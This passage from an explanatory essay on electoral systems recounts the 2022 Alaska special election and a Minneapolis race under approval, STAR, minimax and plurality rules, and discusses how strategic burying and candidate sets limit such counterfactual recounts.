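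Begich would have overtaken Peltola if about 35% of the voters with a second choice had also approved of that candidate, assuming the same share in every group. That is an average of 1.25 approvals per ballot, although Clelland gives the threshold as 1.36. Voters in three-candidate approval primaries in St. Louis averaged 1.1 or 1.2. Clelland concludes that Peltola would probably have won, but with a threshold of 1.25 the result would have been close.

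The prediction is firmer under STAR. If everyone gave five stars to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, Begich would outscore Palin by 350,506 to 326,563. Giving second choices more stars would increase that lead. Begich would reach the automatic runoff and beat Peltola there, as long as voters were no more strategic than in the first example.

Minimax and IRV use the same kind of ballot, so researchers can recount an IRV election exactly under minimax, but voters might have filled in their ballots differently under that rule. McCune and colleagues showed that Begich could have lost his place as Condorcet winner in Alaska if more voters had ranked only Palin. Palin's campaign would have had more reason to encourage this under minimax than under IRV, because ranking Begich second could have helped defeat her.

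Even with fixed ballots, the result of a recount can depend on the details of the rule. In the Minneapolis race, Gordon beats Worlobah by 73 votes, Arab beats Gordon by 225, and Worlobah beats Arab by 15 on Todd and Volić's count. Arab wins under minimax if defeats are measured by margin, because Arab's defeat is the smallest. Todd and Volić name Worlobah as the minimax winner, which is the result if defeats are measured by the number of votes on the winning side instead.

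A different rule could also bring a different set of candidates. On Alaska's August ballots, plurality would have elected Peltola. But with party primaries, only one Republican would have faced her, and on the same ballots Begich beats her and Palin loses to her. *Simpler Than You Think* found that average margins of victory fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York and 11.4 in Alaska after the switch to ranked ballots. The comparison can't show that IRV caused the drop, but it is a reason not to treat elections before and after a reform as the same contest.

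Real ballots can't show whether minimax would keep its high simulated scores once parties and voters adapted to it. The American, Scottish and Australian voters in these collections had no reason to bury a rival under minimax, because their ballots were counted under IRV or multi-seat rules. The online polls in Todd and Volić's collection come from a service built for Condorcet voting, and more than a quarter of them have no Condorcet winner. The polls that do have a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, so ties and cycles could easily arise by chance. Burying can also create a cycle, and no one can tell from the ballots alone which polls, if any, it affected.
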